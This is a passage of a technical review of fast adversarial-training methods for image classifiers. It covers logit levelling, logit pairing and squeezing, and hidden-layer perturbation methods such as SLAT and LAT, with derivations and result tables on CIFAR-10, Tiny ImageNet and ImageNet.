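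The logit method improved robustness only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on perturbed images by at most 1.6 points across all thresholds, while clean accuracy fell by up to 5.9 points. On ImageNet, raising γ from 1.86 to 19.17 improved accuracy on perturbed images by 2 points. At 19.17, the program was levelling almost every image.

Qian and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer a small threshold, since it gives nearly the same robustness in less time and with better clean accuracy. They may be right if the images that matter are those closest to the boundary, which even a small threshold catches. But the results fit equally well with levelling having almost no effect on robustness. A run with γ = 0, which is ordinary training with the same network and schedule, would help distinguish these explanations. Their reported ImageNet range starts at 1.86, and the ordinarily trained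 network there can't replace a γ = 0 run if it really was a ResNet-18.

They also don't report how much the results vary between random seeds. Without that information, differences of 1.6 or 2 points are hard to interpret, especially on CIFAR-10, where training lasted only four epochs.

### The 2023 version and the missing white-box test

*Adversarial training in logit space against tiny perturbations* (Guan, Shao and colleagues, 2023), published in *Multimedia Systems*, is a later version of the work. Four of its five authors were on the original team. The abstract again claims shorter training, better robustness and less effect on clean accuracy than existing methods, based on experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It mentions no white-box attack. The new title is more modest than the old one, and "tiny perturbations" describes a threshold calibrated at ε = 0.01 much better than it describes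 a comparison with networks trained at 16/255.

The method appears to have no public code, no independent replication, and no published white-box or AutoAttack result. Running 20-step PGD on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 200,000 pass pairs, counted per image. This is the same number as four epochs of EAE training on 50,000 images, so the basic test would take about three minutes on the same hardware. Without that test, the evidence supports at most the claim that, on CIFAR-10, a network trained on levelled logits resists perturbations made on a VGG-16 better than an ordinarily trained network does.

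## Whether a change in the logits protects against a change in the pixels

Levelling pushes a network to separate the top two classes more strongly on unaltered images. An attacker changes pixels, so the method helps only if this stronger separation also increases the pixel change needed to cause a mistake. A first-order estimate of that pixel change shows why stronger separation may not increase it.

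### The distance to the decision boundary

Let $m_j(x) = z_y - z_j$ be the margin of the correct class over another class $j$. If the margin changes roughly linearly, moving every colour value by ε in the worst direction lowers it by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x m_j(x)\rVert_1$. The margin reaches zero when this reduction equals $m_j(x)$, so the distance to the nearest boundary is roughly

$$d(x) \approx \min_{j \neq y} \frac{m_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x m_j(x) \rVert_1}$$

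The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, appears because it is the dual norm of L-infinity. The L1 norm of a linear function's weights is the most the function can change under a perturbation of L-infinity size 1. For an L2 budget, the dual norm is L2 itself.

Suppose an image's top logit exceeds the runner-up by 3, and the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels has an L1 norm of 200. The boundary is then about 0.015 away, or 3.8/255. To withstand a perturbation of 8/255, the image would need a margin above 6.3 with the same gradient, or a gradient norm below 96 with the same margin. Doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles both the margin and the gradient norm, to 6 and 400, so the distance is still 0.015.

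The runner-up does not always have the nearest decision boundary in pixel space. If a third class's logit is 4 below the top logit and the gradient of that margin has a norm of 400, its boundary is only 0.01 away. Levelling would still raise the runner-up's logit, because it uses only the logits.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derived the same formula and compared its predictions with accuracy under single-step attacks. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, the formula predicted 55.0% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 56.2%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at the much larger budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.7%, but the measured accuracy was 95.3%. The formula overestimates accuracy under stronger attacks, since 20-step PGD reduced the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 45.8%. It is more useful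 for explaining what makes a network robust than for certifying that a particular image is safe.

### What adversarial training does to the margin and the gradient

Shafahi and colleagues found that, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training narrows the margin but shrinks the gradient far more. As an invented example, if the margin falls from 12 to 3 and the gradient norm from 2,000 to 75, the distance grows from 0.006 to 0.04. They attribute the narrower margins to the cross-entropy loss, because a network is wrong more often on perturbed images and the loss is high when it is wrong by a large margin.

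*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that adversarially trained networks have narrower margins, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's margins were most often close to zero and seldom above five. That network kept 41.5% accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks, while the ordinary network, which had much larger margins, fell to 0%.

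Within the adversarially trained network, however, images with large margins were much more likely to survive an attack. The margin is therefore useful for comparing images within one network but misleading for comparing networks. Qian and colleagues' calibration compares images within one network, so it doesn't show that raising all the margins will make a network harder to attack.

Levelling directly changes only the numerator of the distance formula. Its loss has no term for the gradient at the pixels, and it does not train the network on perturbed images, which could reduce that gradient. The gradient may still change as a side effect, but nothing in the method ensures that it shrinks.

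Label smoothing, which penalises large margins, shows that changing the output alone can do little for robustness. In Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST experiments, it shrank the gradient but shrank the margin at least as much. Networks trained with it classified over 99% of clean digits correctly, but none under 40-step PGD.

In one case, robustness does come from the logits. A student network can acquire much of an adversarially trained teacher's robustness by copying the teacher's logits on clean images, without training on perturbed ones. Seguin and colleagues reproduced this earlier finding and then altered the teacher's logits. Small alterations weakened or removed the student's robustness, and the scores of the wrong classes mattered. They conclude that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to produce robust networks. Levelling is about as simple as a change to the logits can be.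 It treats every selected image alike and adds no information about the other classes, while the teacher's logits contain the results of a full run of adversarial training.

### The existence theorem

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the logits may not correspond to a small change in the pixels. They rely on the margin threshold to select images for which it does, and offer a theorem in support. Suppose $x'$ is an adversarial image within ε of $x$, measured by the L2 norm. The theorem then asserts that there is an adversarial logit vector $z'$ and a constant $c$ such that

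$$\lVert z' - z \rVert_2 \le c\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_2$$

For ordinary networks, robustness to small changes in the logits protects against small changes in the pixels. An adversarial input $x'$ near $x$ produces logits $z'$ that give a wrong class, and $z'$ is close to $z$ because the network's output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes.

The method relies on the converse of the theorem, because it starts from an altered logit vector and assumes that some image within ε of the original would produce it. This requires the network to be sensitive enough to changes in the pixels, but the theorem only sets an upper limit on that sensitivity.

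In the worked example, the margin of 3 is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 3.63, so the program levels the image. But the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.015, which exceeds the 0.01 budget of the attack used for calibration. The gradient norm would have to exceed 300 for that attack to reach the boundary. An image with a margin of 5 and a gradient norm of 1,000 is only 0.005 from the boundary by the same estimate, yet the program does not level it. Even when an attack can reach the boundary, the image it finds there may not have the levelled logits, since the other eight scores will usually have changed too.

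The assumption also becomes less plausible as training succeeds. Small pixel changes move the logits of a more robust network less, so fewer of the altered logit vectors correspond to images within the budget. If levelling did make a network robust, it would increasingly train the network on logits that no attacker could produce within that budget.

The published proof is less direct and has additional problems. Qian and colleagues assume that the latent space is a smooth surface, or manifold, inside the space of images. They project $x$ and $x'$ onto the nearest points of this surface and use the coordinates of those points as $z$ and $z'$. The proof does not connect these coordinates to the logits, which are the outputs of a network. The usual manifold hypothesis does not provide that connection, because it concerns natural images, which may well cluster near such a surface. The proof also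 does not use the network's layers, so it cannot establish that $z'$ leads to a wrong class.

They also assume that every image within ε has a unique nearest point on the surface. This holds close enough to a smooth surface but can fail further away. For example, the centre of a circle is equally near to every point on it. They assert in the proof that some small enough radius exists, but the attacker's budget is already fixed and may be larger.

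The most serious problem arises when $x$ and $x'$ project onto the same point. The proof then sets $z' = z$, which satisfies the inequality, but $z$ belongs to a correctly classified image and so cannot be adversarial. This case may not be rare, because Shafahi and colleagues describe adversarial images as lying just off the surface of natural images, and a perturbation perpendicular to that surface disappears in the projection.

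### An early warning about the last layers

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues observed unbounded activations outgrowing a fixed perturbation. For example, a perturbation of 0.1 changes an activation of 2 by 5%. If the network multiplies its activations by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, it computes the same function, but the same perturbation now changes the activation by only 0.5%. Levelling can lose its effect in a similar way when the logits grow.

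They tried rotating the vector of activations instead of adding to it, because a network can't make a rotation relatively smaller by increasing its activations. Training succeeded, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of perturbing the input. On networks whose units saturate, perturbing the input and perturbing the hidden layers worked about equally well.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argue that adversarial training is clearly useful only if the network has the capacity to learn to resist the perturbation. With a hidden layer and enough units, a network can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant around each training point. Perturbing the final hidden layer leaves only the last layer to learn this, and it can't, because it only takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies softmax. They therefore expected underfitting when they perturbed the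 final hidden layer, and they observed it. Their best results with hidden-layer perturbations never involved perturbing that layer.

Most of this evidence concerns error on unaltered digits, so it is only suggestive about robustness. But the capacity argument applies even more strongly to the logits, because no trainable layer follows them. With no later layer that could learn to absorb a perturbation, the network can only adapt by changing the logits it produces before they are perturbed.

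### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Levelling was not the first attempt to get robustness cheaply from the logits. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed three related penalties. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds to the training loss $J$ the squared distance between the logits of each clean image $x_i$ and those of its perturbed version $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \rVert_2^2$$

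Here $f$ gives the logits, $n$ is the number of images in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. ALP still needs an attack at every step. Clean logit pairing doesn't, because it applies the penalty to random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing is simpler still. It penalises the size of the logits and also needs no attack. Kannan and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the training images for both of these attack-free methods.

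Clean logit pairing began as a control experiment and worked unexpectedly well. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training. In transfer tests, these methods, which take less compute than adversarial training, were slightly ahead of it, with 96.8% to its 96.0% on MNIST and 55.8% to its 55.4% on SVHN. The most striking claim was that ALP raised white-box accuracy on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9%, in a test where the attacks took at most ten steps.

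Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported attacks on a released ImageNet model at the same budget of 16/255. Raising PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy considerably. An attack with up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. An attack that accepted any wrong class reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots showed that the loss around test images was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, so gradient-based attacks needed more steps to succeed.

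Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model had also learned its labels from clean images only, whereas they mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. The 0.6% is therefore stronger evidence against the released model's robustness than against ALP in general.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested all three penalties more widely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack from many random points. The strongest attack used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on the other datasets. The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 elsewhere, and each figure comes from 1,000 test images. The Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted.

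| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
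| Tiny ImageNet | Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ALP, released model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing was 11 points ahead of adversarial training under the default attack but 5 points behind under the strongest one. For some MNIST images, the attack succeeded only from a few starting points. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, didn't expose the problem either when run from a single start, and the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy.

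ALP did better when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, but the benefit depended on the mix of training images. When half the images were clean and half perturbed, adding ALP raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet. When all the images were perturbed, ALP barely changed robustness, and it reduced clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 4 points. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains were real robustness or the effect of a distorted loss surface.

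### The later case for logit regularisation

Shafahi and colleagues tried to make logit squeezing work by using much stronger penalties, and they stress that it also needs the Gaussian noise. On MNIST, a network trained with squeezing but no noise had 0% accuracy under PGD. Noise alone gave between about 1% and 23%, and squeezing with noise reached 79%. This fits the distance formula, because noise changes the pixels, so training depends on the network's behaviour around each image. When squeezing and noise were combined, the gradient shrank and the margin grew.

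The MNIST result is still doubtful because the attack took only 40 steps. With squeezing strength and noise level both set to 0.5, the network scored 72.4%. Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed network, with the same nominal settings, scored 70.6% in a similar test, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 5.0%.

The CIFAR-10 result is harder to dismiss. A squeezed network had a clean accuracy of 90.5% and an accuracy of 49.7% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 46.9% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and Shafahi and colleagues concede that it is less robust than the adversarially trained one. They tested restarts and longer attacks separately, so combining the two could reduce its accuracy further. Yet the squeezed network did better in a transfer test, with 67.8% against the 64.4% that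 Mądry and colleagues reported from their own tests. Qian and colleagues' claim of robustness depends on this kind of test, which here favours the less robust network.

Logit regularisation has a stronger case as an addition to adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen point out that ALP's penalty contains a squeezing term, as expanding the square shows:

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2 - 2a^{\top}b$$

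ALP penalises $\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2a \cdot b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the logits of the clean and perturbed images. The squared norms penalise large logits, and only the last term rewards similarity. Adding just a penalty on the logits' size, called logit squeezing, to adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain. A further experiment combined PGD training with label smoothing, logit squeezing, a separate pairing term and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, with SPSA run on 1,000 images.

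| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| PGD training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| PGD training with ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| PGD training with the combination | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

The combination's lead over plain PGD training falls from 5.9 points under 1,000-step PGD to 2.5 under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen interpret this as a sign of some gradient masking alongside a real gain. The gain is probably real but small, since each SPSA score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and it came with a 7.3-point loss in clean accuracy. Later work still uses the idea to supplement adversarial training, through label smoothing throughout Pan and Yao's benchmark and in the losses of NuAT and Pan's reset method. All of these methods still perturb the pixels,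 so none shows that changing the logits can replace the attack.

### What a convincing test would include

A test of levelling should measure the margin and its gradient separately, on the same images, for a levelled network and for an ordinary one trained on the same schedule. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine backward passes per image, one for each rival class. If margins and gradients have grown in proportion, levelling has only rescaled the logits. If the estimated distances to the decision boundary have grown, stronger attacks can test whether the gain is real.

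Those attacks have to use the levelled network's own gradients. Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest trying several step sizes, hundreds of steps and many restarts, and counting an image as robust only if every attempt fails. AutoAttack would be a good minimum, since one of its losses doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, which levelling can change. The budgets should include 0.01, for which Qian and colleagues set the threshold, and the standard 8/255.

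Accuracy should also fall to zero when the attack's budget is unlimited, but passing this check proves little. Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed CIFAR-10 network passed it and still lost almost 9 points of accuracy when the attack went from 20 to 1,000 steps. Testing on a single dataset isn't enough either. Under the same 10-step attack, Summers and Dinneen's label-smoothed networks kept 41.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on CIFAR-100.

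The assumption behind levelling would also be easy to test directly. After each epoch, an experimenter could take 1,000 of the training images that the program levels, run PGD on them within the calibration budget and count how many reach the boundary. A low count would mean that PGD cannot carry out most of the attacks that the levelled logits represent. If the count fell during training, the network could be becoming robust, or its gradients could just be becoming less useful to PGD, so the experimenter would also need to run the stronger attacks on the same images.

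## Perturbing hidden layers during training

Later layers can learn to compensate for a perturbation in a hidden layer, but not for one in the logits, which have no layers after them. Hidden-layer methods range from one that takes barely more computation than ordinary training to one that adds a second multi-step attack to PGD training.

### Reusing gradients from the previous batch

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at every hidden layer, uses it to update the weights and then discards it. Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, store the sign of this gradient at each convolutional block and add it to the activations of the next batch:

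$$h_l(x^{t+1}) \;\leftarrow\; h_l(x^{t+1}) + \epsilon_l \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_l} L(x^{t}, y^{t})\big)$$

Here $h_l$ denotes the activations at block $l$, and $x^t$ and $x^{t+1}$ are images in the same position in successive batches. The strength $\epsilon_l$ depends on the range of the gradients at that block. The backward pass then updates the weights and replaces the stored signs. Each batch needs some extra memory but only one forward and one backward pass, the minimum for training the whole network.

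A gradient from one image can make a network misclassify another if it is applied to the hidden layers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested this on a small network that classified 92.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Perturbing each image's pixels with the gradient of the previous image barely changed the accuracy, but perturbing all the intermediate layers in this way reduced it to 21.7% at a strength of 0.1. FGSM on the image's own pixels reduced it to 41.6% at the same nominal strength, although the two scales are not really comparable. The previous image's gradient probably has more effect in later layers because they respond to features that many pictures share, while a pixel gradient depends on where the object's edges are in one particular picture.

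Sankaranarayanan and colleagues explain that the stored gradient pushes the activations towards a wrong class when the two images have different labels, which happens about nine times in ten on CIFAR-10 with random shuffling. But the formula doesn't guarantee this. A gradient that raises the loss on a picture of a dog lowers the dog score and raises the scores of classes that the network confuses with dogs. Adding it to a picture of a truck makes the truck look less like a dog, and does harm only if it also raises the score of a class that the network might confuse with trucks. The measured fall in accuracy shows that the perturbations are harmful in practice, but not that they do harm by pushing activations towards a wrong class.

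The method improved accuracy on unaltered images, which was its main purpose. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 94.1% for a 56-layer ResNet and from 92.1% to 92.7% for a VGG network. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points. On the full ImageNet dataset, the method raised the accuracy of an AlexNet trained for 60 epochs from 56.1% to 59.2%, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do not report testing that model against attacks.

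They tested robustness only on CIFAR-10 and only with FGSM. These are the accuracies in per cent for a VGG network:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 67.5 | 49.6 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| FGSM on the pixels | 88.7 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 77.1 |
| Hidden layers, image's own gradients | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 69.9 |
| Hidden layers, previous batch's gradients | 91.2 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 68.4 |

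The stored gradients work almost as well as the image's own gradients, which require an extra forward and backward pass. However, FGSM is too weak an attack to show that any of these networks is robust. If ε refers to the 0–1 colour scale, FGSM training reached 77.1% with a perturbation budget more than three times as large as the one under which Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7% against AutoAttack. A network that has suffered catastrophic overfitting can score this high under FGSM and still have no accuracy under PGD. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to improve clean accuracy with little extra computation, but they don't establish whether it makes networks robust.

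### SLAT step by step

Single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), from Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, takes one extra pass pair and uses the gradients of the image itself. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. It runs a forward pass on the unaltered images and a backward pass down to the pixels. On the way, the backward pass computes the gradient at every hidden layer, and the program keeps the gradients at a few chosen layers.
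2. It builds a perturbation for the pixels and for each chosen layer $k$, with a step size $\eta_k$:

$$\delta_k = \eta_k \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k} L(x, y)\big)$$

3. It runs a second forward pass, adding $\delta_0$ to the pixels and each $\delta_k$ to the activations when the pass reaches layer $k$.
4. It runs a second backward pass from the resulting loss and updates the weights.

Perturbing a chosen set of layers takes two forward-backward passes, the same as FGSM training, because computing the pixel gradient also produces the hidden gradients. If the set contains only the pixels, the method is FGSM training.

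Every perturbation is computed from the unaltered image, so the hidden perturbations do not reflect how the pixel perturbation changes the activations they are added to.

Park and Lee perturb the pixels and two early layers, using a step size of 8/255 at all three. This is the standard budget for pixels but an arbitrary choice for activations, which have no fixed range. They only tried reducing the step size, to 60% of 8/255, and found that robustness was high at the full value. A larger step in the hidden layers might have worked better.

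### The penalty that SLAT implies

A small perturbation $\delta_k$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_{h_k}L^{\top}\delta_k$. To first order, the effects of perturbations at several layers simply add up. Multiplying each component of a gradient by its own sign gives its absolute value, so

$$L_{\text{perturbed}} \approx L + \sum_k \nabla_{h_k}L^{\top}\delta_k = L + \sum_k \eta_k \lVert \nabla_{h_k} L \rVert_1$$

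For example, suppose a layer has three activations, a gradient of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and a step size of 0.03. The perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the loss rises by about 0.018, which is the step size times the gradient's L1 norm of 0.6. Training on the perturbed loss is therefore roughly equivalent to training on the clean loss with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient at each chosen layer. SLAT gets this penalty from an ordinary training step, whereas GradAlign has to differentiate through a gradient to add its own gradient penalty.

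Park and Lee then connect this penalty with local linearity, the condition that single-step attacks depend on. The first-order estimate goes wrong when the loss curves, and the leading part of the error is proportional to $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at that layer. Writing $g$ for the gradient there, they approximate $H$ by $gg^{\top}$, which gives

$$\delta^{\top}H\delta \approx (g^{\top}\delta)^2 \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\,\lVert g\rVert_2^2 \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2\,\lVert g\rVert_1^2$$

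A smaller L1 norm then puts a tighter limit on the curvature, so the loss should stay closer to a straight line.

This argument depends mostly on the approximation of $H$, which can be badly wrong. For example, the loss $50u^2$ has zero gradient at $u = 0$, so the approximation gives zero curvature there, but the second derivative is 100.

The argument is also partly circular, because the first-order expansion holds only while the loss is nearly linear and can't guarantee that training will keep it that way. FGSM training has the same implied penalty at the pixels, and it still collapses. The derivation gives a reason to hope that the hidden-layer terms help, but this has to be tested experimentally.

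Park and Lee's measurements are consistent with their account. After training, the SLAT network had smaller gradients than the other networks at all three perturbed layers. Its loss rose almost linearly along the adversarial direction, while the loss of the FGSM and Fast networks curved sharply. These measurements don't establish the mechanism, since a network that avoids collapse for another reason might well look similar.

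### What SLAT achieved

Park and Lee trained every method on the same network, WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as a standard ResNet of its type. They trained for 30 epochs, or 72 for Free training, on one Titan X GPU, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent and training times in minutes for some of the methods.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Time |
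|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 84.86 | 48.65 ± 0.08 | 383.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GradAlign | 82.88 | 46.22 ± 0.30 | 297.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLAT | 85.91 | 44.62 ± 0.11 | 104.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free | 76.57 | 41.02 ± 0.20 | 119.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast | 90.76 | 0.44 ± 0.50 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 87.42 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 100.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 7 steps | 59.59 | 26.00 ± 0.20 | 392.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | GradAlign | 58.63 | 24.07 ± 0.15 | 240.5 |
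| CIFAR-100 | SLAT | 59.56 | 23.02 ± 0.14 | 101.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD, 7 steps | 48.92 | 18.78 ± 0.14 | 3,098.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | GradAlign | 48.73 | 18.34 ± 0.07 | 2,032.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SLAT | 48.77 | 16.38 ± 0.16 | 785.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | FGSM | 36.47 | 6.63 ± 9.38 | 779.8 |

On CIFAR-10, SLAT took 27% as long as PGD training. Its models were 4.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack and 1.1 points more accurate on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, it took 25% as long, and its models were 2.4 points less accurate under AutoAttack and almost equally accurate on clean images. Park and Lee report no experiment on the full ImageNet.

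These times are believable because they match the amount of computation. SLAT took 4% longer than FGSM training on CIFAR-10, and PGD training took 3.7 times as long as SLAT. PGD training should take 4 times as long as SLAT by the simple count of passes, and 3.4 times as long by the finer count. Qian and colleagues' times for the logit method, by contrast, were mostly shorter than the count allows.

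SLAT's robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. Its accuracy was 47.1% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by 3.0 points between the same two attacks. Park and Lee also compare the logits from two kinds of single-step attack and take the small difference as proof that there is no masking, but the AutoAttack result is much better evidence.

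SLAT's benefit over plain FGSM training seems to be stability. FGSM and Fast training both collapsed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Park and Lee reproduced Fast training's published robustness with its original settings, but it collapsed when they extended training to 30 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, the results for plain FGSM training are exactly what two runs with zero robustness and one with 19.9% would give. If so, the FGSM run that did not collapse was more robust than the average SLAT network and even the average PGD-trained network.

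Park and Lee also tried a simpler way to prevent the collapse, cutting the FGSM step to 90%, but accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was only 3.1%. Adding hidden-layer perturbations to Fast training raised this accuracy from 3.9% to 45.0%. But they report no control run with random noise of the same size in the same layers. Since extra noise in the pixels helps N-FGSM avoid collapse, the direction of the hidden perturbations may matter less than their presence.

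Nobody seems to have compared SLAT with the best later methods under equal conditions, but a rough comparison is possible through GradAlign, which was tested both alongside SLAT and in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Under AutoAttack, SLAT was 1.6 points below GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points below on Tiny ImageNet. In the benchmark, N-FGSM was 0.2 points below GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 above on Tiny ImageNet, while LIET was 2.0 points above GradAlign on both. The networks, schedules and GradAlign settings differ, so these results give little indication of the exact gaps between SLAT and the later methods. Still, N-FGSM would probably beat SLAT, and like SLAT it needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes.

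Independent replications of SLAT are hard to find, and recent work on catastrophic overfitting has mostly pursued other remedies. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still described single-step training as prone to collapse, and their method penalises outlying weights instead of perturbing activations. Lin noticed that the perturbation lowers the loss on some training images instead of raising it. A few such images appear before the collapse, which suggests that the network is already slightly distorted. SLAT could be used to detect these images with almost no extra computation, because its two forward passes already compute the loss before and after the perturbation.

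### Early or late layers

On CIFAR-10, Park and Lee tested which hidden layers to perturb, always perturbing the pixels too. In WideResNet, conv1 is a single convolution applied directly to the pixels, and conv2, conv3 and conv4 are groups that contain almost all the other layers.

| Hidden perturbations after | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 and conv2 (standard SLAT) | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% |
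| conv3 and conv4 | 84.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four | 81.41% | 47.30% | 43.58% |

With perturbations only after conv3 and conv4, the network had no robustness, like one trained with plain FGSM. This fits the penalty argument. The gradient at an early layer depends on every layer above it, so keeping it small constrains most of the network. But the gradient after conv4 depends only on the last few operations, so the layers below can still make the loss nonlinear. Park and Lee conjecture a similar explanation.

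Adding the later perturbations to the early ones lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 point. The experiment supports perturbing early layers, but it covers only one network and one dataset, and it doesn't show which early layer matters most because it doesn't test conv1 and conv2 separately.

Perturbing deeper layers improved clean accuracy in experiments by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, although it did not help prevent collapse in SLAT. Their VGG network reached 89.4% with ordinary training, 89.5% when only the first layers were perturbed, and 91.3% when the perturbations were extended to progressively deeper layers.

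Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, propose a rule for choosing the layers. They attack an ordinarily trained network and measure the relative change in each layer's activations:

$$\frac{\lVert h_l(x') - h_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert}$$

They select layers whose change is well above average and add this quantity as a penalty during adversarial training. Dividing by the size of the activations is sensible, because it stops the network from reducing the penalty just by rescaling them. Early layers stood out in both VGG-19 and WideResNet, which agrees with SLAT.

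The evidence that the penalty helps is weak. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.03 from 72.2% to 73.4% for VGG-19 and from 47.1% to 48.2% for WideResNet. Khalooei and colleagues report improvements of 8.52% and 7.55%, but they calculate these from accuracies summed over five perturbation budgets, including zero. The average improvements per budget are 1.7 and 1.5 points. The method also keeps the multi-step attack on the pixels, so it saves no time.

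### Adding a hidden-layer attack to PGD training

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) presents Latent Adversarial Training (LAT), a method that uses hidden layers to improve a network already trained with PGD.

They began by attacking the hidden layers of PGD-trained networks. To set a budget for each layer, they ran a pixel attack and measured the largest change in any activation there, averaged over the test images. This ties the budget to changes that real images can cause, unlike SLAT's fixed 8/255. Within these budgets, the networks were much less robust to attacks on a hidden layer than to attacks on the pixels.

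This comparison probably exaggerates the weakness. A pixel attack may change one activation by the full budget and most others by far less, while the hidden-layer attack can change all of them by the full budget. Many of the activations it produces may not correspond to any image within 8/255 of the original.

Kumari and colleagues motivate the repair with a bound on sensitivity. If the lower part of a network magnifies a change by a factor of at most 5 and the upper part by at most 4, the whole network magnifies it by at most 20. If training lowers the upper part's factor to 2, the bound falls to 10, provided the lower part doesn't become more sensitive.

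For each batch, LAT runs PGD on the pixels and a separate PGD attack on the activations that the clean image produces at one chosen layer. It then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\omega \, L_{\text{pixel attack}} + (1-\omega)\, L_{\text{hidden attack}}$$

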